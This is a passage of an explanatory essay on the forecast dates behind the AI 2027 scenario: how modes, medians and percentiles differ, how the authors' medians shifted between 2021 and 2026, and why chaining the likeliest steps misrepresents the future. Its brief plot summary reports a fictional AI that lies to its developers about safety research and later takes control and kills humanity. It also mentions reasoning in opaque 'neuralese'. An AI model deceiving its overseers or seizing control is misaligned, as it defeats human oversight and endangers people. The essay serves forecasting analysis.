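# Telling the most likely path in AI scenarios when the authors' median dates are later

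## What a dated AI scenario is and how a forecast date is summarised

A dated AI scenario is a story about the future of artificial intelligence in which each event happens in a particular month or year. The writer usually starts in the present and works forward. For example, a company might finish a new model in the spring, and a government might notice over the summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, wrote an early example, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021. The best known is *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues.

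In a timeline forecast, by contrast, the forecaster names a milestone, such as the automation of programming, and states how likely it is to arrive by each of several dates, with some probability left over for "much later" and "never". Together, these probabilities form an arrival distribution.

A dated AI scenario gives each event one date, even when its author thinks many are possible. If AI takes over programming in March 2027, for example, it can't also do so in 2034. Readers then have to work out what the author meant by the chosen date. This became a public argument with AI 2027 because it set the decisive events in its authors' most likely year, while their median dates, by which they thought the events were as likely as not to have happened, were later.

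In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, Eli Lifland, one of the five authors, gave the group's reasons for writing the story. He said that many people claimed some sort of AI takeover could happen, but few of them worked out what it would look like. A concrete story gives people something specific to disagree with, and they are more likely to finish it than an abstract argument. Lifland also acknowledged that a detailed statement is less likely to come true than a vague one.

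### AI 2027 in brief

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander published AI 2027 on 3 April 2025. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates coding in early 2027. Its AI systems then take over AI research and by the end of that year produce superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Along the way, China steals the company's model, and OpenBrain's researchers discover that their AI has been lying to them about safety research. Company and government officials must decide whether to press on, and AI 2027 gives an ending for each choice. In the "race" ending, they press on, the AI gains control of nearly everything, and in 2030 it kills humanity with a bioweapon. In the "slowdown" ending, they switch to a design that people can monitor better and get a superintelligence that obeys a small committee,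 which uses its power largely for good.

The authors called this "one of many possible futures" and said that their goal was predictive accuracy. They also published ordinary forecasts next to the story, in a side panel and in supplements on computing power, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security. ("Takeoff" is the stretch between the automation of coding and superintelligence.)

Superintelligence is where story and forecast differ most visibly. In the story it arrives in December 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, took the story's date for automated coding, March 2027, as given and estimated how long the remaining steps would take. Their middle estimate for superintelligence was April 2028, and the range to which they gave 80% probability ran from June 2027 to some time after 2100. Even with the first milestone pinned down, then, they allowed for most of a century.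 The story had room for one month. (Alexander's launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, had superintelligence arriving "by early 2028", so the authors did not treat even that month as exact.)

The first milestone was uncertain as well. For *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) asked three professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch when AI would automate coding. Their combined middle estimate was 2033, with an 80% range from 2027 to after 2050. The story's year, 2027, is at the early edge of that range.

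### Mode, median, mean and percentile

A whole distribution is awkward to quote, so people boil it down to a single date. There are several ways of doing this, and an invented example keeps them apart. Suppose that at the start of 2025 a forecaster gives these probabilities for the arrival of some AI milestone:

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
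|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2% | 2% |
| 2026 | 8% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 10% | 55% |
| 2030 | 8% | 63% |
| 2031 | 6% | 69% |
| 2032 | 5% | 74% |
| Later or never | 26% | |

The mode is the most probable single value, so the modal year here is 2027, with 20%. "Most likely year" sounds stronger than it is, because this forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the milestone will not arrive in 2027 and a 70% chance that it will not have arrived by the end of that year. The bottom row of the table has a higher probability than 2027, but it can't be the modal year because it doesn't represent a single year. The mode also depends on the length of the periods being compared. In five-year blocks, the same forecast peaks at 2025 to 2029, with 55%, which does not single out 2027.

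A percentile is the date by which the forecast event has a given chance of having happened. Here the 10th percentile is the end of 2026, meaning the event has a 10% chance of happening by then, and the 30th percentile is the end of 2027. Lower percentiles are earlier dates, so a "10th percentile scenario" is a fast one, which confuses readers who expect a high number to mean rapid progress.

The median is the 50th percentile, the date by which the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. In the example, the running total is 45% at the end of 2028 and 55% at the end of 2029. The median therefore falls in 2029, about halfway through if the forecaster spreads that year's 10% evenly over the months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's research group, the AI Futures Project, uses the same definitions of modal year and median arrival date in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since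 AI 2027* (2026). The group also warns against confusing the median with the date its computer model produces when every input is set to its median value, which is sometimes far from the median of the model's simulated runs.

The mode and median differ here because the distribution is lopsided. The forecast event can't happen before today, so the early side is short, while the late side extends for decades. Statisticians call such a distribution right-skewed, after the long tail on the right of the graph, and this tail usually makes the median later than the mode. Suppose the forecaster grows more doubtful and moves five percentage points from 2028 to "later or never". The median then moves to the end of 2029, but the mode doesn't change.

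Real forecasts can be far more lopsided than the invented one. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Lifland put the 10th percentile for the full automation of coding at mid-2027, the median at mid-2032 and the 90th percentile at 2085. The 10th percentile is five years before the median, and the 90th is more than fifty years after it.

The mean is the average of all the possible dates, each weighted by its probability. For AI milestones it is close to useless, because it needs a date for every outcome and "never" has none. If the forecaster enters "never" as infinitely late, the mean is infinite, however small the probability. If they leave it out, they have changed the question to when the milestone will arrive supposing that it does, and the answer still hangs on guesses about the distant future. Split the bottom row of the table into 16% for arrival after 2032 and 10% for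 never. If the late arrivals average 2045, the mean of all arrivals comes out in late 2031. If they average 2100, it comes out in mid-2041. The median is in 2029 either way, since it depends only on how much probability lies beyond it and not on how far. (It has a limit of its own: a forecaster who gives "never" more than half the probability has no median date at all.)

A forecast can also depend on how the question is asked. Researchers can ask experts for the probability of arrival by 2040, or for the year by which the probability reaches 50%. Both questions are about the same probability curve, so the answers should be consistent, but they differed hugely in a 2023 survey of AI academics that AI Futures Project cites.

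### What is supposed to arrive

A forecast date also has to be tied to a specific milestone. When the AXRP host, Daniel Filan, asked why the story had superhuman AI in 2027, Lifland first asked which kind of superhuman AI he meant, because the answer depends on the milestone. The group has used several milestones and revised some of them.

In 2025, AI Futures Project's main milestone was the superhuman coder. Under Lifland and Jurkovic's definition, a company must be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run thirty times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer. The group later switched to the Automated Coder, which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.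 This milestone is easier to reach because it doesn't require thirtyfold speed or headcount. A forecaster who switched milestones without changing any belief about the technology would therefore have to give a somewhat earlier date.

The Superhuman AI Researcher, or SAR, must also be good at what the group calls research taste, which means choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. The definition of SAR has changed, so a SAR date from spring 2025 and one from late 2026 refer to different milestones. In April 2025 a SAR had to do the job of the best human AI researcher thirty times faster and in thirty times the numbers. By December the group had dropped both multipliers. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, describe SAR as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers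 in the world without any AI.

Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the leading human experts in nearly every kind of mental work, not just AI research. A system meets the group's test if, placed in the present with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. The group means TED-AI when it plots its forecasts for "AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Superintelligence is more advanced, and its lead over the best human must be twice the best human's lead over the median professional.

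These differences are large enough to change a headline. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues all expected SAR to arrive in 2027, but the probabilities they gave for TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. A reader who took the first forecast as a date for AGI would have expected something the forecasters thought roughly as likely as not. The academics in the 2023 survey gave medians 69 years apart, 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task and 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations, though it is hard to see why the second should take so much longer.

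The problem remains even when the milestone is close. According to a post on Planned Obsolescence, the blog of the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, a person who expects powerful AI within a few years can easily double or triple their median by changing the definition. The post separates three stages in the automation of any field. The first, adequacy, comes when machines can make some progress without humans. Farming has not reached it, because its tractors still need people. Parity comes when losing the machines would hurt output more than losing the humans, and supremacy comes when removing the humans would raise output, as it already would in chess. For AI research, the post's guesses are a couple of years to adequacy, another couple to parity and up to one more to supremacy. The same person could therefore truthfully say that AI will automate AI research in "about two years" or "about five",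 depending on which stage they mean.

Forecasts also have conditions, which people tend to leave out when they repeat the date. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed no catastrophe, no deliberate slowdown and no serious supply chain disruption. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that the group had not made clear whether its forecasts allowed for government slowdowns. They wrote that future forecasts would assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Two dates are comparable only if the milestone, the summary and the conditions all match.

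Filan asked Lifland whether readers should have taken the story as plausible, as most likely, or as the median outcome. Lifland answered that the team wanted it to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. On timing, he said, they had tried to give what they thought most likely, though one could debate whether that meant "the median or the mode or whatever". Under the invented forecast above, a writer using the mode would set the story in 2027, and one using the median would set it in 2029. A writer warning of a fast outcome might use the 10th percentile, at the end of 2026. Another might ignore the distribution, build the story one likely event after another, and use whatever date results. Which of these, if any, should a story's date represent?

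## How AI 2027 came to be set earlier than its authors' medians

When the team behind AI 2027 started drafting in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of AGI was 2027, so they built the story around that year. He moved his median to 2028 in February 2025, but by then they had a nearly finished draft, and they left it set in 2027.

Kokotajlo was the lead author, and his opinion on dates counted for more than his colleagues', partly because AI 2027 was the sequel to a story he had written alone.

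### The 2021 story

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* for a workshop on "vignettes", short concrete accounts of how the future might go. He tried to make the story as realistic as he could, meaning that he knew of no other trajectory "similarly detailed and clearly more plausible to me". He wrote a history of 2022, supposed that all of it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and carried on year by year. He complained that most storytellers start with an ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas reality runs from past to future.

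A story can meet this standard and still be very unlikely, because its author only has to be unable to think of a more plausible one at the same level of detail. Kokotajlo acknowledged that at numerous points he found his own text implausible, couldn't come up with anything more plausible, and moved on. He fully expected the real world to diverge from it quickly.

The standard doesn't mention a median, but Kokotajlo titled the piece *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)* when he posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum (kokotajlod 2021). Whole futures can't be put in order the way dates can, so they have no median, and he presumably meant something looser, like "middle of the road".

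The loose wording did no harm in 2021, because the story never reached AGI. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was then about 2029. AI Futures Project reconstructs his earlier medians as roughly 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020. He had meant to continue the story to "singularity/extinction/utopia/etc.", but he admitted in the launch post for AI 2027 that he "chickened out" and published only as far as 2026. If he had continued, he would have needed a date for AGI, which readers could have compared with his median.

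The 2021 story held up well enough that people wanted the rest. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander joked that Kokotajlo "got it all right" and then listed the exceptions. The flood of AI propaganda never came. Both of the dates Alexander corrected were too late. The story had AI first beating people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, in 2025 and the United States restricting chip exports to China in mid-2024, but both happened in late 2022.

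### Drafting and the decision not to rewrite

For AI 2027, the team kept the 2021 method. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, and then each later period until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the result and did it again.

Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024, with Kokotajlo "helping a bit", as he recalled on AXRP. Larsen joined around the middle of that year. Dean worked part-time on the computing and security forecasts, and Alexander, who volunteered from October, rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. (Alexander dated the start of the project to the summer of 2024, so published accounts of its length differ by about half a year.)

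Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 since December 2022. By Lifland's account, Kokotajlo reasoned in early 2024 that AI systems were already very good at most things except long, multi-step tasks that require them to notice and correct their own mistakes. He thought companies had done little training aimed at such tasks, and that a few more tenfold increases in it might be enough. He also couldn't find a benchmark on which AI would still be short of the maximum score after 2027 if current trends continued.

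Lifland did not share this forecast. In January 2024, while he was drafting a story about 2027, his own median for AGI was 2038.

| When the forecast was made | Kokotajlo's AGI median | Lifland's AGI median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 by December | 2050 |
| January 2024 (first draft) | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
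| February 2025 | 2028 | no new figure |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |

AI Futures Project pieced these figures together from old posts, survey answers and memory, so a difference of one year means little, especially in the early rows. Lifland's 2060 figure was for "transformative AI", a related but looser milestone. The trend is still clear enough. The two main forecasters began eleven years apart and ended three years apart, and nearly all of the change was in Lifland's forecast. He has said that he forgets why he shortened it in mid-2024, but that it was at least partly because he spent a lot of time around people who expected AGI sooner.

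The authors' views were too far apart for a story with one date to represent them all. There doesn't seem to have been a formal decision to follow Kokotajlo. Lifland told AXRP only that the timeline was similar to the lead author's median when they began writing, and that Kokotajlo had the overall vision for the project and contributed much of the high-level narrative. A compromise between the two would have put AGI in about 2032, which neither was arguing for, and would have needed a different explanation of how AI develops. Following one person's view at least gave the story a consistent set of reasons.

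In February 2025, Kokotajlo announced that his median had moved to 2028. He gave as his main reason the "benchmarks and gaps" argument that Lifland and Jurkovic were developing for the project's timelines supplement. The forecaster first estimates when AI will reach the top of RE-Bench, a set of realistic engineering tasks from AI research. They then list the gaps between an AI that can do this and one that could replace a company's programmers, such as handling very large codebases or working without automatic tests, and estimate how long each gap will take to close. Kokotajlo thought the "pretraining slowdown", a run of disappointing results from training larger models, had made him more willing to accept the argument. Early versions of the same work had already moved Lifland's forecast earlier, because they gave earlier dates than he expected. The work brought the two men's forecasts closer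 together, but it also left Kokotajlo, the lead author, with a median later than the date in the scenario.

The team considered shifting the scenario back by about a year, but decided that this would take a lot of time and would not change the story's implications. They would have rewritten it if the modelling had persuaded them that 2027 was implausible, which is a much weaker requirement than matching anyone's median. Lifland said on AXRP that the team could adjust the computing figures late on without much trouble, but that moving the intelligence explosion to 2028 or 2029, or making it twice as fast or slow, would have meant "a pretty large amount of work". The timelines and takeoff supplements were among the last parts they finished, and mostly explained the authors' reasoning rather than supplying the dates.

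The team began to justify the 2027 date as a mode only after it had stopped being a median. In January 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that 2027 was still his median year for AGI. At launch in April, Alexander explained that the story stayed in 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's "modal prediction (and because it would be annoying to change)". That November, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a notice to the website calling 2027 their modal year at the time of publication.

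The later description may still be correct, since a right-skewed forecast with its median in 2028 can easily peak in 2027. But the team didn't choose 2027 by looking for the forecast's peak. If they had done so in January 2024, when Kokotajlo's median was 2027, they might have chosen an even earlier year because of the same skew. The mode gave them a reason to keep the date once the original reason no longer applied. Lifland was also more cautious on AXRP than the team was in the notice, saying that basically all the team members saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, "or close to the modal year".

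### Where the authors and forecasters stood in April 2025

Kokotajlo's median, 2028, was the closest to the story's date. He gave AGI roughly a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, so even he thought it more likely than not that AGI would arrive later than it does in the story.

Lifland's median was 2030 for the superhuman coder and 2031 for AGI. Two variants of the timelines model gave 2027 and 2028 for the coder. He chose a later date because the model might be flawed or incomplete, and because other approaches mostly gave later dates. He then added a year to get from the coder to AGI.

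Alexander gave no single year. He wrote that he and other members of the team had medians "later in the 2020s or early 2030s" and expected automation to go more slowly. He suggested that readers treat the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario". He was counting from the slow end, so this is the 20th percentile in the usual terms. Another co-author, apparently Larsen, also placed the story at around his own 20th percentile, with a median in the early 2030s. Dean's median does not seem to be on record. For the authors who gave such a figure, the story's date fell between the 20th and 40th percentiles, which made it a fast outcome but not a remote one.

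The timelines supplement gives separate forecasts, some of them by people who did not write the story. They are for the superhuman coder, which should arrive before AGI. Jurkovic, who was not an author of AI 2027, had a median of 2028, with an 80% range from 2026 to 2040. The FutureSearch forecasters had a median of 2033. They disagreed with Kokotajlo by more than the five years between that and his median of 2028, because his was for AGI, the later milestone.

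Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch explained the disagreement in a post subtitled "Not So Fast". His group used the benchmarks-and-gaps method and roughly accepted Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast for the benchmark. They differed over how long the gaps would take:

| Gap between the benchmark and the real job | FutureSearch | Lifland and Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering complexity | 11 months | 3 months |
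| Working without feedback | 18.3 months | 4.5 months |
| Cost and speed | 13.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Other gaps | 14.7 months | 4.3 months |

The differences add up to more than three years, and the largest is over feedback. Developers train AI on tasks whose results they can check. Schwarz argued that if a software project takes people six months, it's hard to see how developers could produce or check training examples of such projects much faster. Lifland and Jurkovic expected AI that could handle longer tasks to overcome more of this problem by itself.

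Schwarz also pointed out that the supplement's headline chart was a "within-model" forecast, which leaves out factors outside the model, such as wars, lawsuits and government intervention. Accounting for such factors moved Lifland's median from 2028 to 2030 and Jurkovic's from 2027 to 2028. The chart's dates were therefore closer to the story's than the forecasters' overall forecasts were.

### Later, then earlier again

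The authors' forecasts moved away from the story's timeline over the rest of 2025, then back toward it in 2026. Entries in the table are medians unless marked as probabilities.

| When the forecast was made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
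| January 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AGI | about 1.5 years sooner | about 1.5 years sooner |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | 50% before 2029 | – |
| November 2026 | SAR | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | TED-AI (AGI) | 35–65% before 2028, across all the forecasters | as for Kokotajlo |

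Lifland attributed his first delay, in July 2025, to corrections to the timelines model and to evidence that AI tools were slowing some programmers down. The later delay came largely from a new model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that improvements made since April had shifted the results by roughly three to five years. Most of that shift reflects better modelling rather than evidence of slower AI progress. Kokotajlo also thought that events were running somewhat behind the scenario, and by November he was giving his estimate as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Several newspapers reported the change as an expert postponing the end of the world.

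The group then used the story to measure the pace of AI progress. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the story's numerical predictions with what had happened and estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this to about 75% in the summer as more data came in. Continuing at 65% would put the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029, but they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would delay it.

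By April 2026 the forecasts were moving earlier instead of later. AI Futures Project relied heavily on the "time horizon" measured by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of coding task an AI can complete with a given reliability, based on how long the task takes a person. The project had estimated that this was doubling every 5.5 months. After a revised version of the measure and results from new models, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and reduced the length of task he thought an AI would need to handle to count as an Automated Coder from three years to about one.

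In August the group added two more methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding "uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. In the simplest version of the uplift method, the amount above 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 and the doubling time at 5 months, and guessed that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The full model gives an earlier date because its doubling time shrinks as AI takes over more of the work.

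Kokotajlo got similar answers from all three methods, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. He then moved his forecast one month earlier to account for the story's track record, since progress at 75% of the story's pace implied an Automated Coder in mid-2027. His median became November 2027, eight months after the story's date for automated coding, although the Automated Coder is an easier milestone than the one in the story. The others, including Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast with a median of January 2029, gave later dates and were much less certain. Lifland and colleagues list 80% ranges of January 2027 to April 2030 for Kokotajlo, January 2027 to January 2050 for Halstead, and June 2027 to October 2070 for Lifland. Part of the apparent change since April may come from the group's new condition that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

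### The update of November 2026

On 10 November 2026 the group published a much larger change, under a title stating that the intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027 "after all". All its forecasters now expected SAR in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development substantially. Three months earlier Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, had given SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

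The main new evidence was a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which they calculated was five months ahead of the AI 2027 story. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

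They then tried several quick ways of projecting the date of SAR from the new figures. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027, depending on how they handled uncertainty in the inputs. Extending Anthropic's published figures on how much of its research AI had automated gave late 2027. The latest date, mid-2028, came from a method that used employees' own estimates of how much AI helped them. They also returned to their full model and kept only the simulated futures that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. The median date for SAR in those futures was February 2027, but it was later when they also had to match a smaller speed-up in May.

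These methods are not fully independent, because several rely on the same burst of progress, much of it at one company. METR would not have been surprised by a true rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, and a rate near the bottom of that range would leave much less to explain. METR also hadn't worked out why its model had failed, though it offered some hypotheses. It called its analysis "highly preliminary" and said it had published quickly because the matter was urgent. Still, most of the projections gave dates in 2027 without allowing for any further speed-up from automation.

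The forecast had returned to the story's year for different reasons. In 2024 Kokotajlo was guessing what more training on long tasks would do. In November 2026 the group was extrapolating from an acceleration that METR believed was already under way. Nobody had that evidence in April 2025, so the new forecast doesn't show that the authors' later medians were unreasonable at the time, or that the story matched them.

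Some outsiders accepted the direction of the update but not its size. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under", and worried that people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it was only a possibility. He also thought that many forecasters should have taken the evidence into account months earlier. AI companies had been describing their own acceleration for some time, he wrote, and a METR report from inside Anthropic should not have been such a surprise.

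## The most likely year, the most likely path and the most likely next step

When Kokotajlo and colleagues called 2027 their "modal (most likely) year", they meant the peak of a forecast for a single milestone. But people also use "mode" and "most likely" to describe whole stories and the way a writer puts a story together. A modal path is the complete sequence of events that is more probable than any other sequence described in equal detail. A writer produces a step-by-step path by repeatedly choosing the most likely next event, given what has already happened in the story. All three can give different dates, even when they come from the same beliefs.

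The most likely year, path and next step are easy to confuse. Max Harms did so in *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), published on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization. He started with forecasts from two prediction sites, Metaculus and Manifold, which peaked around the end of 2027 and had medians in 2031. He then described AI 2027's method as repeatedly imagining the most plausible next step. From these he moved to a "modal narrative", which he considered more likely than any other particular story and in which humans lose control at the end of 2027. He may be right about that story, but it doesn't follow from either premise. The peak of a forecast gives only the most likely date, and choosing the most likely next step each time doesn't always produce the most likely story.

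### One modal year, several medians

A modal year doesn't determine the rest of a forecast, so people who disagree strongly can have the same one. Randaly (2025), in *Comments on "AI 2027"*, pointed out that the forecasts published with the story had medians of 2028, 2030 and 2033 for the superhuman coder. Lifland replied that the forecasters' modal years were all roughly 2027. Schwarz, whose group had the 2033 median, likewise wrote that 2027 was one of the most likely years in all the model-based forecasts.

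A forecast can have 2027 as its most likely year and 2033 as its median if it spreads the probability over many years. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to all the years before 2027 combined, 9% to 2027, and then 8%, 7%, 6%, 6%, 5% and 5% to the next six years. The running total passes 50% in 2033. The forecaster can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year, even though its probability is only 9%.

### Why the likeliest steps can miss the likeliest path

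An invented example shows how the most likely year, the most likely path and the most likely next step can lead to different forecasts. A company is trying a new training method that has a 60% chance of working. If it works, AI will automate coding in 2027, 2028 or 2029. If it fails, the company might find a quick substitute in 2028, but it will probably have to wait for a much larger data centre in 2030.

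| Does the method work? | Year AI automates coding | Chance of that year, given the first column | Chance of the whole path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (60%) | 2027 | 40% | 24% |
| Yes | 2028 | 35% | 21% |
| Yes | 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| No (40%) | 2028 | 25% | 10% |
| No | 2030 | 75% | 30% |

A writer going step by step first decides that the method works, because 60% is more than 40%. They then choose 2027, the likeliest of the three years that can follow. The finished story has a probability of 24%. The modal path has a probability of 30%, and in it the method fails and automation comes in 2030. The modal year is 2028, with 31%, because two different paths lead to it. (The median also falls in 2028, since the running total is 24% at the end of 2027 and 55% a year later.)

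The writer goes wrong at the first step by looking only one step ahead and choosing success because it is more likely than failure. The 60% for success is then divided among three outcomes, while most of the 40% for failure goes to a single outcome, so the most likely path begins with failure. Similarly, a program that always picks a language model's most likely next word may miss the most likely sentence.

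Rewriting helps a little, because writers working on a second draft know where each early event leads and can change it. The AI 2027 team scrapped its first version and started again. But to find the modal path, the team would have had to compare the probabilities of complete stories. The table has only five of these, whereas a scenario with thirty events and three options for each allows about 200 trillion.

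When the steps are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't affect the chances of the next, choosing the most likely outcome at each step does give the most likely path. But that path may still be a poor guide to what will happen.

### Why the likeliest path can be unrepresentative

Suppose a computer generates a picture of 10,000 pixels, each with an independent 51% chance of being black and a 49% chance of being white. The most probable picture is entirely black, because each pixel is more likely to be black than white. But that picture would practically never appear. Nearly every picture would have between 4,750 and 5,050 white pixels and look like grey static.

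Both facts are true because there is only one all-black picture, while the number of pictures with 4,900 white pixels has more than 3,000 digits. Each of these is less probable than the black one by a factor of about 1 followed by 85 zeros, but together with the pictures that have close to 4,900 white pixels, they account for almost all the probability. Someone who wanted to show a friend what the computer's pictures look like would do much better to pick a grey one, even though it is less probable than the black one.

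The documentation for Stan, a programming language for statistics, describes a version of this for the normal distribution, or bell curve. Values near the peak are common for one quantity, but when many independent quantities are drawn at once, almost no draws land close to the single most probable combination, which has every quantity at its peak. The squared distance from the peak, measured in standard deviations, follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per quantity. With a hundred quantities, about 99.5% of draws are between 8 and 12 standard deviations from the peak in total, although each quantity is usually off by only about one. A story with a hundred numerical details, each at the writer's best guess, has the same problem, because the real world can differ from the story as a whole even if no detail is badly wrong.

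Missing events are more serious than small differences in a hundred numbers, which may not bother a reader much. Lifland gave an example on AXRP. If there is a 3% chance each month that "some super crazy thing happens", a writer who picks the most likely outcome for each month will leave it out every time. Lifland called the result "a bit degenerate".

If such an event has a 3% chance of happening each month, the chance of none over thirty months, roughly the time from AI 2027's publication to the autumn of 2027, is 0.97^30, or about 40%. The chance of at least one is about 60%, but the story with no events is still the most likely path. A story with one event in March 2026 and none in any other month has a probability of only about 1.2%, less than a thirtieth of the uneventful story's. A writer who doesn't want to leave out something that will probably happen therefore has to put it in a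 month when it almost certainly won't.

Lifland's 3% was only an illustration, and an actual scenario could be disrupted by more than one kind of event. In the MIRI essay, Harms listed tariffs on AI chips, a major terrorist attack, a war over Taiwan, a chief executive who turns out to be a criminal, and drastic new laws. If five independent kinds of event each had a 3% chance of happening per month, the chance of avoiding all of them for thirty months would be about 1%. The uneventful path would still be more probable than any other single path described month by month.

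Harms called AI 2027 "unrealistically smooth" for this reason, and he saw that there was no easy way to fix it. A couple of weird, important events would make the story as strange as real history tends to be, but those particular events would probably not happen. He was using "realistic" in two senses. A story can be realistic because it resembles the histories that are likely to occur, as a grey picture resembles the computer's usual output. It can also be realistic because its specific claims are likely to be true. Adding detail forces these apart, since every surprise makes the story more typical and less probable. (Harms also thought the step-by-step method made stories run early, which is a separate problem from leaving events out.)

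### How categories decide what is most likely

Scenario writers can avoid the uneventful story by first estimating some overall feature, such as how many surprises there will be, and then choosing the details. Physicists treat a box of gas in a similar way. The most probable arrangement of every molecule isn't useful to them, so they work with quantities such as pressure, which summarise huge numbers of arrangements.

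But the answer depends on how the writer divides up the possibilities. In the 3% example, the chance of no event in thirty months is about 40%, of exactly one about 37%, and of two or more about 23%. The most likely number of events is still zero, but the chance of at least one is about 60%. The same forecast therefore leads to a quiet story if the writer asks how many events there will be, and an eventful one if they ask whether there will be any.

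Dates have the same weakness. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 a 15% chance and every other year less, so 2027 is the modal year. The forecaster also knows that an enormous data centre will open in March 2028, and puts 4 of that year's 15 percentage points on that month. If they spread the 20% for 2027 evenly, each month of that year gets about 1.7%, and March 2028 becomes the modal month. A story set at the most likely date would therefore take place in 2027 if its writer planned by year, but in 2028 if they planned by month. The median doesn't depend on this choice, because it is found by adding up probability from the earliest date until the total reaches 50%.

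The calendar gives everyone the same months and years, but there is no standard way to divide up the goals that an advanced AI might have. Suppose a writer thinks there is a 30% chance that the AI will be aligned, meaning that it wants what its developers intended, and a 70% chance that it will be misaligned. If the writer splits "misaligned" into ten specific goals and gives each 7%, "aligned" becomes the most likely single entry, although the writer thinks misalignment is more than twice as likely. Splitting "aligned" into several versions as well could reverse the result again.

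The AI 2027 team avoided this by making the broad choice first. Lifland told AXRP that for the "high-level things", including misalignment, they tried to say what they thought was most likely, and then had to fill in details they knew were unlikely. In the story, the AI comes to value knowledge, resources and other things that are useful for almost any purpose for their own sake. Lifland recalled giving this outcome perhaps a 10% or 20% chance, and said an AI's exact goal is so hard to predict that anything specific will be improbable.

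Choosing in this order still requires the writer to judge which categories are the broad ones. A writer who started instead with whether the AI's goals are simple or messy, or whether it cares about any human at all, could end up with a different story. But alignment is a good place to start, because humanity's survival depends on it in AI 2027. Grouping two goals together loses little if they would lead to much the same ending, but it hides something the reader needs to know if the endings would be very different.

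Technical breakthroughs show why the length of the period matters as well as the category. In any one month, the most likely outcome for any particular breakthrough is that it doesn't arrive, so a writer who checked a list of possible breakthroughs each month could reach automated coding without including one. Over two years, however, at least one may be likely to arrive, and the writer can then pick a leading candidate even if its own chance is well below half. AI 2027 includes "neuralese" in March 2027, a method by which AI systems reason in streams of numbers instead of written words. In the MIRI essay, Harms considered it a point of major uncertainty, since it would need an algorithmic breakthrough to be at all efficient during training. He was much more confident of another advance in the same month of the story, in which developers repeatedly use extra computing power to get better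 answers from a model and then train the next model to produce them directly. A forecaster can reasonably doubt neuralese and still think a story with no breakthroughs would be less believable.

### How the team chose events

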